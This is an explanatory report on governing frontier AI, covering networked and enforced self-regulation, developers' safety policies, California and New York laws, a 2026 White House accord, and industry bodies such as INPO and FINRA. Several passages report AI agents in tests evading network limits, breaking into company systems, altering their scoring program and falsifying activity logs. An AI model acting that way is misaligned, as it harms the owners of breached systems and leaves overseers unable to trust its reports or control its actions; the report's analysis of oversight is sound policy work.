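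The control of oil pollution from tankers is a clear case of networked regulation. Treaties obliged states to prosecute ships that discharged oil, but this had no effect. Enforcement then shifted to bodies that did not profit from the pollution. Classification societies, which certify that ships are soundly built, refused to certify tankers without equipment that reduced discharges. Insurers would not cover uncertified ships, so builders had no reason to build them. Compliance with the equipment rules reached 98 percent.

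But rules did not usually spread through this kind of coercion. According to the review essay *Modeling Globalization from the Bottom Up* (2005), Braithwaite and Drahos found that modelling was the most consistently important mechanism. Modelling means learning from an example that others have put into words or images, not just copying what a neighbour does. Braithwaite and Drahos add that new business practices more often came before the laws requiring them than after. A leading company raised its standards, others followed, and legislators then made the new practices mandatory.

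In the book's *Conclusions* (online edition, 2020), Braithwaite and Drahos rank the US government as by far the most influential actor, and large American corporations as the most consistently effective at enrolling the power of states. Their interviews are good evidence of how people changed global rules, but weaker evidence of how often networks succeed, because people who played a crucial part in a global agreement are easier to find than people whose campaigns failed. The theory has forty-four general conclusions and no master mechanism, so it is also better at explaining a result afterwards than at predicting one.

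### Combinations that help and combinations that hurt

Adding partners does not help if their methods conflict. Neil Gunningham and Peter Grabosky addressed this problem in *Smart Regulation* (1998), a book about environmental policy. They gave the pyramid three sides: one for government, one for businesses that regulate themselves, and one for third parties such as NGOs, banks and insurers. A regulator can escalate up one side or move across to another. If an industry association's warning to a polluter fails, for example, a large customer might threaten to leave before the agency considers prosecution.

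Gunningham and Grabosky sorted combinations of instruments by their effect on each other:

- Some nearly always help. Making companies publish their emissions supports almost any other measure, and a voluntary scheme for going beyond the legal minimum works well alongside a law that enforces the minimum.
- Some undermine each other. A pollution tax lets companies that can cut emissions cheaply cut the most, while others pay. A fixed limit for every factory takes away that choice, and with it the savings that justify the tax.
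- Some work better in sequence, such as self-regulation first and government rules if it fails.
- For others, the effect depends on the circumstances.

In frontier AI, the riskiest combination may be confidential incident reporting and punishment based on the reports. Each makes sense alone, but a developer that expects a fine for what it discloses will disclose less. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar problem with holding named individuals responsible for risky decisions. If penalties follow bad outcomes, people choose the decision that is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. The paper proposes judging people by whether they disclosed the evidence and answered warnings, even if the decision turned out badly.

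### Orchestrators and intermediaries

Governments can enlist private bodies in several ways. *International Organizations as Orchestrators* (2015), by Kenneth Abbott, Philipp Genschel, Duncan Snidal and Bernhard Zangl, classifies these ways by whether the government deals with its target directly and whether it has binding control.

| | Binding control | Voluntary influence |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct** | Hierarchy: an agency orders a company to act | Collaboration: an agency and a company agree on what the company will do |
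| **Through another body** | Delegation: a government grants powers to another body and can withdraw them | Orchestration: a government supports a body that already shares its aims |

An orchestrator can bring organisations together, give them money or information, and endorse their work, but it cannot give them orders. Orchestration therefore suits governments with few powers, provided that a capable partner with similar aims already exists. The American government's voluntary review of new AI models is collaboration, because officials deal directly with developers. It would become orchestration if officials left the testing to independent evaluators and only supported the evaluators' work.

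Abbott, Snidal and David Levi-Faur describe the resulting chain in their regulator–intermediary–target model (2017). Regulators use intermediaries for their expertise, staff or independence, or because others trust them. But an intermediary also interprets the rule, and its interpretation may become the one applied in practice. The target can capture the intermediary, and a regulator that depends on the intermediary for all its information may not notice.

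### Following one safety rule to a developer

In September 2026, Anthropic committed itself to giving outside evaluators permanent access like that of an employee, and OpenAI made the same commitment. Suppose that the US government adopted a rule that AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) must not leave their test environment, and relied on these evaluators to check it. The rule could lose force at every step:

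1. The government writes the rule but knows less than the developer about how test environments work. Someone else has to decide what counts as leaving one, so the government loses some authority over what its rule means.
2. The developer's systems record what the agents do. Engineers may miss a warning sign or misread it, and the agents may tamper with the records.
3. The evaluator sees what its contract allows it to see. Exceptions for security or trade secrets can keep important evidence out of reach.
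4. The evaluator finds a breach and tells the developer's managers. It can question, warn or publish, but it cannot halt the test, so most of the rule's authority disappears here.
5. The government receives a report with the confidential details removed, perhaps after the developer has moved on to its next model. Unless a statute lets officials order a halt, they can only persuade.

The second step has already failed. Drawing on a report by a UN scientific panel, Rosenbacke and colleagues describe an incident between May and July 2026. Agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got around network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also altered the program that scored them and falsified their activity logs. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May, but OpenAI did not understand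 its wider significance until an audit in July. An outside evaluator might or might not have recognised the danger before the audit.

After OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests. It found three cases, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. No regulator is reported to have ordered the search. Anthropic's response resembles the modelling that Braithwaite and Drahos describe, and it produced information that might have been lost in a formal chain of oversight.

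Rosenbacke and colleagues want to restore authority at the fourth step by turning the evaluator into a supervisor. All the developers would pay into a shared fund, so that no developer could cut off its own supervisor's funding. The supervisor could stop any action on a short, published list, such as releasing a model above a stated capability level or letting agents operate outside a test environment. A contract could create this power, but Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that a developer facing a costly stop might withdraw from the contract or move its work elsewhere. They therefore expect lasting supervision to need a statute.

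### When several schemes cover the same company

A frontier developer may face several such chains at once. In *Transnational Business Governance Interactions* (2014), Burkard Eberlein, Abbott, Julia Black, Errol Meidinger and Stepan Wood set out a framework for studying how such schemes interact. They distinguish competition, coordination, co-optation and chaos, and note that two schemes may cooperate on one task, such as writing rules, while competing on another, such as monitoring.

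Cases from Braithwaite and Drahos's research illustrate the first three. A European environmental management standard that required companies to keep improving their performance competed with the ISO 14000 series, and American businesses fought, with partial success, to keep that requirement out of the ISO version. Tanker insurers and classification societies coordinated, since each relied on the other's refusal. Pfizer and its allies co-opted the trade system by using its enforcement procedures to protect patents.

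AI governance was poorly coordinated in September 2026. Within a month, developers and others produced a call to slow development, a code of conduct for Microsoft's models, plans for evaluators inside companies, a list of options from the UN panel and a strategy for Europe. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that debates stall when people try to settle so many details at once. They propose that every developer first answer the same questions in public: who inside and outside the company can say no, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. This would at least let outsiders compare developers' answers, even if the schemes remained separate.

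### Many overseers, and who answers for failure

Regulation is polycentric when several partly independent bodies share the work and none is in charge of the rest. Black argued in a 2008 article that each body in such a regime needs others to accept its right to regulate, and that groups accept it for different reasons. Some want the body to follow the law or treat people fairly, while others care about its results or want a say in its decisions, so satisfying one group can alienate another.

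An evaluator inside an AI company would face this problem from its first day. The developer will not open its systems to someone who might reveal trade secrets, but the public has little reason to trust an evaluator that publishes nothing. Security officials may want the results classified. The people best able to do the work have often worked for a developer, which gives them credibility with engineers but makes campaigners doubt their independence. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest giving the supervisor the full record of each decision and the public a summary, with a reason for anything withheld. Everyone might tolerate this, but outsiders would still have to trust the supervisor about the evidence they could not see.

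Having many overseers could make each one more accountable. Braithwaite pictures guardians in a circle, each watching the others, instead of a hierarchy in which nobody watches the one at the top. His research on mine safety gives this some support. In *Regulatory Capitalism* he reports that company safety departments, joint committees of managers and workers, and elected union inspectors together mattered more than state inspection, though state inspection gave them their strength.

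Other cases suggest that overseers can also rely on each other to do the overseeing. In aviation, the regulator let Boeing check its own 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people. The Swiss financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest one, before the bank collapsed in 2023.

The tanker scheme avoided both failures because an insurer or a classification society could keep a ship out of business by itself, and neither profited from the pollution. If a body can only advise, it can blame those who ignored its advice, and they can reply that the advice was unclear. Rosenbacke and colleagues make a similar point about rocket launches, where a "no-go" from one station holds the launch. But each additional veto is another chance to block something harmless, and a developer's rivals or political opponents would have reasons to want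 a veto.

Many bodies oversee frontier AI in 2026, but few can veto a developer's decisions. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how each could act alone. Investors could refuse to hold shares in a developer that won't answer their questions, hospitals and banks could refuse to buy from it, and governments could write the questions into their contracts. But each can also leave the job to the others. An investor can assume that the government has tested the model, while the government points to the company's evaluators and the evaluators point to their contract. To make it harder to pass on responsibility this way, Rosenbacke and colleagues want each answer to include a named decision-maker, a date, a number that others can measure, and a power to stop that someone has used or tested. They would also have supervisors record their reasons when they decide not to act.

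Their case rests on fifty older mechanisms, including quarantine and the football referee, chosen as illustrations and not tested against a sample of failures. Three of the four authors also work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind. For now, they ask only for publication, because a developer can publish without waiting for its competitors. Publication would show who could have stopped a dangerous model but did not, without giving anyone outside the company the power to stop a later one.

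## Safety rules that AI companies write for themselves

Frontier AI developers usually write the safety rules they are held to. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) each drafted their own frontier safety policy, and no agency had to approve it. Since January 2026, a California law has required the largest developers to follow the safety rules they publish, and a similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. How tightly such rules bind a company depends on who approves them, who checks compliance and who punishes a breach.

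### Regulating how a company plans

In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer distinguish three points at which a government can intervene in a company's work. Under technology-based regulation, the government can tell a fish processor which refrigerator to buy. Under performance-based regulation, it can limit the bacteria in the finished fish. Under management-based regulation, it can make the company work out where its fish might spoil and write a plan to prevent it. Coglianese and Lazer argue that this last approach suits industries where the other two fail.

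| | Results are easy to measure | Results are hard to measure |
|---|---|---|
| **Companies are alike** | Prescribe a technology or a result | Prescribe a technology |
| **Companies differ** | Prescribe a result | Require each company to plan |

Frontier AI belongs in the bottom right cell because developers build and sell their models in different ways, and nobody can measure a catastrophe that has not happened. President Trump made a rougher version of this argument when he defended self-policing in September 2026. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that he told journalists the models were so complex that outsiders would find it very hard to get into them.

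But a government that knows too little to write the rules may also know too little to recognise a bad plan. Management-based regulation therefore works best when the company already has its own reasons to prevent the harm. A fish processor, for example, loses customers if its products make people ill. An AI developer would also suffer from a disaster it caused, but most of the damage would fall on other people.

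The best evidence comes from pollution regulation. Massachusetts, for example, makes factories plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals but does not make them carry out the plans. Lori Bennear's *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007) compared about 31,000 American manufacturing plants, some of them in the fourteen states with planning laws. Plants that had to plan cut their toxic releases more than the others did, and the difference lasted for up to six years. Planning can evidently change what companies do. However, the effect may be weaker for AI developers, because postponing a model rarely saves money, whereas using fewer chemicals may.

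### Enforced self-regulation

A plan has more force when breaking it is an offence. John Braithwaite proposed this in a 1982 article, *Enforced Self-Regulation*, and he and Ayres later gave it a level of its own in their pyramid for whole industries. In a coal mine it would work like this:

1. The company writes safety rules to suit its own mine.
2. The agency approves the rules or sends them back if they are too weak. Unions and other outsiders can comment.
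3. The company's own compliance group inspects the mine and reports breaches to the managers.
4. If the managers overrule the group, its director has to tell the agency, and breaks the law by keeping quiet.
5. The agency audits the compliance group's work and prosecutes serious breaches of the company's rules.

Braithwaite expected company inspectors to find more problems than government inspectors, because they know the site and can go anywhere in it. Managers may also take rules more seriously if they wrote them themselves. But an agency would have to read and approve a separate rulebook for every company, company lawyers could write loopholes into the rulebooks, and the compliance group would still depend on its employer for pay and promotion.

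An agency would have only a handful of rulebooks to read in frontier AI, so the first objection matters little there. The second matters a great deal, because the rulebooks may have some loopholes that only the developers know enough to notice.

### From capability threshold to release

A frontier safety policy resembles the plans that food regulators require. A food processor sets a limit, such as a minimum cooking temperature, and decides in advance what to do with a batch that misses it. An AI developer's limit is a capability threshold, which describes something dangerous that a model could do or help people do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model reaches High for weapons if it gives novices meaningful help in making a known biological or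 chemical threat. It reaches Critical in any of the three fields if it could open an entirely new route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3, September 2025) sets thresholds called Critical Capability Levels, including one for harmful manipulation, which OpenAI does not track. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026) covers chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research.

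The developer then tests whether a model has reached a threshold. It might ask the model to troubleshoot laboratory procedures, set it hacking exercises, or compare how well novices do with and without its help. Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each critical level to give itself time to prepare. None of these tests is fully reliable. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model crossed the weapons threshold, but it could no longer rule this out, so it applied the stricter safeguards. OpenAI made the same choice two months later with ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks for a user.

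The two main kinds of safeguards are those that prevent misuse of a model and those that prevent theft of its weights, the numbers that make it work. To prevent misuse of Opus 4, Anthropic added software that scans conversations as they happen and blocks help with biological weapons. Safeguards against theft include limits on how fast data can leave the company's servers. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also requires them during development, because such a model could do damage before any customer used it.

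Next, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each decide whether their own safeguards are good enough, and nobody outside the company can veto the decision. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of employees reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. Executives then make the decision, which a board committee can reverse. At Google DeepMind, an internal governance body has to accept a safety case, a written argument that the risk is acceptable. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide.

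Finally, the developer publishes some of its results, usually in a document called a system card or model card. Companies have done this inconsistently. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. OpenAI itself decides which of its models count as frontier models, so outsiders who disagreed could not overrule it.

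A company can also change a rule just before the rule would apply. In the month it released Opus 4, Anthropic amended its policy so that the stricter security standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic may have had good reasons, but under enforced self-regulation it would have had to explain them to an agency before making the change.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

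The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, went further than its rivals' policies ever have. In it, Anthropic committed to pausing the training of more powerful models, or delaying their release, whenever its safety measures had not kept up with their capabilities, regardless of what competitors did. Version 3.0 dropped this unilateral commitment in February 2026.

The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In it, Anthropic promises a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances, and a roadmap of safety improvements. Anthropic describes the roadmap's contents as public goals that it will grade itself on, not as hard commitments.

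Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful set the pace and the careful ones can no longer do safety research on the best models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also said that its tests often could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that no company could reach the highest levels of security alone. It cited a finding by RAND, an American think tank, that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. The government action that Anthropic had hoped its policy would encourage had also been slow to come.

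Chris Painter of METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, had seen a draft. He told *TIME* that the change was further evidence that society was unprepared for catastrophic risks from AI, because methods for assessing and reducing them were not keeping up. He approved of the emphasis on public reporting but worried that, without a fixed threshold, danger could grow gradually, with no single moment at which anyone had to raise the alarm.

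The competitive argument is sound but incomplete. Anthropic had promised to comply even if every other developer evaded, which is the worst position in a prisoner's dilemma. OpenAI had already reserved the right in its framework to relax safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones, provided that it says so publicly and judges that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google DeepMind presents some of its safeguards as recommendations for the industry because they would achieve little if only one company adopted them. But if every developer's restraint depends on its rivals', each can wait for the others. Anthropic also knew about competition when it made its promise in 2023, and withdrawing the promise as it became harder to keep gives outsiders a reason to trust its next one less.

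Developers do still hold models back. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the Accord was signed. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said that pacing the company's progress sometimes meant not training a model at all. A company can therefore stop without having promised to, but outsiders can't rely on it to do so.

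### How two states made company policies binding

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must write, publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident involving, for example, a biological weapon or a model that evades its developer's control.

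New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it to resemble California's law, which meant removing the ban and reducing the fines.

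| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| State body involved | Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
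| Who can sue for the penalty | The state attorney general | The state attorney general |

SB 53 also requires a report on each new frontier model by the time it is released, protects employees who disclose serious dangers, and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. As in Braithwaite's design, a developer can be punished for breaking its own rules, but SB 53 does not require a regulator to approve those rules. The developer chooses the thresholds, tests and safeguards, and decides whether to release the model. It has to describe how it uses outside evaluators, but it does not have to hire any. Because a developer can be fined for breaking an ambitious framework but not for following a weak one, a cautious lawyer has a reason to recommend the weak one.

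In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate *Frontier Compliance Framework* to satisfy SB 53 and said that its *Responsible Scaling Policy* would remain voluntary. A developer can change even a policy covered by SB 53 at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A promise to pause that was legally dropped without SB 53 could therefore also be dropped under it.

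An early dispute arose over what a framework meant. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had rated the model High for cyberattacks, and its framework appeared to require safeguards to stop such a model from acting against its developer's wishes. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. If an agency had approved the framework, it could have clarified the wording beforehand. Under SB 53, the company writes the framework and interprets it first, and only the attorney general can take a dispute over its meaning to court.

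The penalties are also small. A developer profits from breaking its framework whenever the gain exceeds the fine multiplied by the probability that the state catches and fines it. The maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, so even certain detection cannot deter a violation worth more than that. The fine is less than a day's revenue (about $1.4 million) for a company that makes $500 million a year, the smallest that the full duties cover.

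Companies may fear private lawsuits more. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, an advocacy group and a law firm filed a class action in California. Duball reports that they accuse OpenAI of breaking the state's computer-fraud law and cite SB 53 to argue that the agents' autonomy does not excuse the company. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its chatbots. A court can award damages in proportion to the harm, but only after the harm has happened.

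### How companies kept earlier promises

Before either state acted, the main American instrument was a set of eight voluntary commitments that the Biden White House obtained in 2023. Seven companies signed in July, eight more in September, and Apple joined a year later. The companies promised, among other things, to test models for dangers before release, protect unreleased weights from theft, help people recognise AI-generated content and report what their models could and could not do. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* still counts the adoption of the White House commitments among the building blocks of a national system.

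*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) used a detailed rubric to score sixteen companies on whether public evidence showed that they had kept the eight promises. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was 53 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and eleven companies scored zero.

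A zero here means the researchers found no public evidence. A company can guard its weights well without telling anyone how, so the scores measure disclosure better than conduct. That is still a serious finding about voluntary commitments, because outsiders get little reassurance from a promise they cannot check. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they meet each commitment, in a form that others can verify.

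The Future of Life Institute, an NGO that campaigns against the uncontrolled development of advanced AI, gathers evidence on each company for its AI Safety Index. A panel of outside experts then grades the companies in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies, Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers, got grades in the D range. No company scored above a D for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

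The institute has its own position to advance, and the grades depend on the judgement of a small panel. But OpenAI's results are still informative, because it did well when researchers scored it against its own promises and only moderately when experts scored it against what they thought safety required. Companies tend to promise things they already do or can easily do, so a good record of keeping promises may partly reflect which promises they chose to make.

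### The Accord

The same worry applies to the Accord of 29 September 2026. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) gives its full name as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Some accounts use only the second half of the title, which can make it look like a separate document. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

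The text fills a single page, with the signatures on another. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, signed it. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Each signatory agreed to four layers of controls and audits, which The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes at length:

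1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. The controls cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
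4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the clause about hacking follows the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic and a similar one at Meta. The second and fourth layers address a related weakness. On the day of the signing, according to Duball, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI might have found it harder to ignore a team that could take its concerns directly to independent directors.

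The Accord resembles the third step of Braithwaite's scheme, the internal compliance group, with an outside auditor added. It lacks the steps that give such a group its strength, because no agency approves the controls and nobody has to tell the government when managers overrule the group. It also sets no capability thresholds and no condition under which a company must hold a model back, so in that respect it demands less than the companies' own policies. Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies were already taking some of the steps in the Accord, or had promised to. NDTV Profit adds that the Accord has no penalties and leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply.

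Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it a start, and the signatories accept in the text that it may later make sense to put the four steps into law. Critics doubted that moral force would be enough. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that it was crucial for the laboratories' intentions to match the public interest, and that incidents like the recent break-ins would have greater consequences as models improved. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, wanted legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers. But federal legislation looked unlikely, because Trump opposed it and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, called consensus in Congress "elusive".

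The September text had no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

| Layer | What each company agreed to do | By |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place | 31 January 2027 |
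| Internal team | Form the team | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Hire an auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The dates show whether a company is late, which was impossible to tell before. But most of them are deadlines for setting things up. A company could meet every one without a completed audit because, as Stan notes, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The order is also awkward, because auditors may start work a month before there are minimum standards to audit against, and the board committee may meet before it has an outside report to read. According to the White House statement quoted by CNA (2026), the companies only "will aim" to hold that meeting.

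The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) may be able to punish a signatory that breaks its word, because it can act against companies that deceive the public. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) argues that this power could reach broken public promises about AI safety. The FTC has long used it to enforce privacy policies, which companies also write for themselves. It usually begins with an order that sets out what the company must do, and a company that violates the order risks a large fine. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating a 2012 order on privacy.

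A vague promise is harder to enforce this way than a specific one. The FTC could probably show that a company had failed to hire an auditor, but it would struggle to show that internal controls were not "robust". It would also have to be willing to act. Duball noticed that Trump left the FTC out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that five days later he named the FTC's chairman as one of the heads of the task force. The chairman is therefore the official best placed to punish a broken promise and also a leader of the body that negotiates with the companies over how to keep it.

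## Industry bodies that police their own members

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause largely because its competitors had made no such promise. An industry body could remove that problem by holding every developer to the same rules, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning one. Other industries have tried this for decades, and the results have depended mostly on whether the body could inspect its members and penalize careless ones.

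### Why rivals would police one another

Companies in the same industry often share a reputation. In 1984 a gas leak from Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public came to distrust chemical companies that had nothing to do with the plant. Companies also share the threat of regulation, because legislators who react to one company's accident usually write rules for the whole industry.

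But a company pays the full cost of its own precautions and gets only part of this shared benefit. Suppose that an industry has n companies of equal size, and that a precaution costs one of them c and saves the industry V in lost sales and new regulation. The company's own share of the saving is V/n, so it takes the precaution unprompted only if

V/n ≥ c,

although the industry as a whole gains whenever V ≥ c. Let V be $100 million and c be $30 million. In an industry of two, a company that spends $30 million gets $50 million back. In an industry of ten it gets back only $10 million, so it would rather rely on the other nine. Economists call this free riding.

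The political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash treat industry schemes as clubs, adapting a theory that the economist James Buchanan published in 1965. A club gives its members a benefit that outsiders can't have, such as a label that reassures customers. The label gives companies a reason to join but not to follow the rules. Careless companies may want it most, since they have the worst reputations to repair. Once customers notice that careless companies have the label, it stops helping the careful members too.

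A club therefore needs inspections and penalties. If p is the probability that it catches a breach and s is the penalty, a member complies when

V/n + ps ≥ c.

In the industry of ten, the expected penalty, ps, must be at least $20 million. If inspectors catch half of all breaches, the penalty itself must be at least $40 million. Expulsion could be that penalty if membership is worth at least that much to the firm.

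V includes only the industry's own losses, so even a strict club of AI developers might choose rules that protect its members' business well but are too weak for a catastrophe that would mostly harm outsiders.

### Nuclear operators as hostages of each other

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 study of INPO *Hostages of Each Other*, because the utilities had realised that another accident anywhere might close every reactor in the country, including the well-run ones.

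Every utility that operates a reactor belongs to INPO. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other utilities spends roughly two weeks at each plant, watching crews work and questioning managers. INPO then grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It does not publish the grades, but its president has presented them to the industry's chief executives at a private annual meeting, where the head of a badly run plant sits among executives whose own businesses that plant endangers. A bad grade can also cost a utility money, because the utilities' mutual insurer considers it when setting premiums.

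Peer pressure has not always been enough. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not fix the problems. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, shut the plant after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company a scathing assessment of its management, and its top executives soon left. Rees concluded that INPO's influence depended on the NRC's power to close a plant.

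Emergency reactor shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but it is hard to say how much, because the NRC tightened its own rules in the same period and every operator had joined INPO, leaving no non-members for comparison. INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid, which neither INPO nor the NRC had caught.

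### Responsible Care and its free riders

The American chemical industry's response to Bhopal was much weaker. In 1988 its trade association adopted Responsible Care and required every member to take part. The programme had six codes on subjects such as pollution prevention, process safety and emergency planning. Companies graded their own progress and reported it to the association, which didn't publish individual results. For more than a decade the association required no outside audit, and it expelled no member for poor performance.

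Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation without Sanctions* (2000). They used government data on toxic releases from about 3,600 plants between 1987 and 1996, weighted by each chemical's toxicity. They compared each company's plants with the releases they estimated were normal for plants of the same size and type. Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to belong to the programme. Once it was running, its members improved more slowly than other companies.

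Members may have differed from non-members in ways that had nothing to do with Responsible Care. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, 2013) used companies' characteristics from before the programme to predict which would join, in order to separate the programme's effect from that of the decision to join. Across roughly 3,000 plants between 1988 and 2001, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. That is a large effect, given that pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4 percent a year.

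In a companion paper, *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), the same two researchers found the opposite effect on accidents, estimating that membership cut them by about 3 per 100 plants a year, or 69 percent. One possible explanation is that the public can trace an explosion to a company more easily than a slight rise in emissions. An explosion can also destroy a company's own factory, which gives the company its own reason to follow good advice on preventing one.

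The trade association eventually moved towards INPO's approach by requiring outside certification. Both results matter for frontier AI, where an industry body might do well at preventing incidents that are embarrassing, easy to trace and expensive for the developer, such as a break-in by the developer's own AI agents. It might do badly when a developer can cut a week of testing without anyone outside knowing.

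### How FINRA regulates brokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is the model for most of the proposed AI bodies. It is a self-regulatory organisation, meaning an industry-funded body that makes and enforces rules for its members, often under state supervision. Its members are more than 3,000 American brokerage firms, and its supervisor is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, describes most of the procedure:

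1. **Membership.** A brokerage firm must join FINRA before it can trade securities. Companies that want to list their shares can choose between stock exchanges with different rules, but brokers have no alternative to FINRA.
2. **Funding.** Industry fees pay for a budget of $1.3 billion, almost as large as the SEC's own.
3. **Board.** The SEC requires a majority of directors to be independent of the industry. The board currently has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry.
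4. **Rules.** FINRA drafts a rule and sends it to the SEC. A minor change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, but the SEC has 60 days to reverse it. A major change goes through public comment and needs the SEC's approval first, which often takes a few months.
5. **Examination.** FINRA staff monitor firms, inspect their records and investigate suspected violations.
6. **Discipline.** FINRA can fine a firm, make it repay customers, suspend it or bar it from the business for good.
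7. **Appeal.** A firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

The SEC must keep final authority over FINRA's decisions because American courts do not allow Congress to give government power to an unsupervised private body. In a 2024 case brought by the broker Alpine Securities, a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

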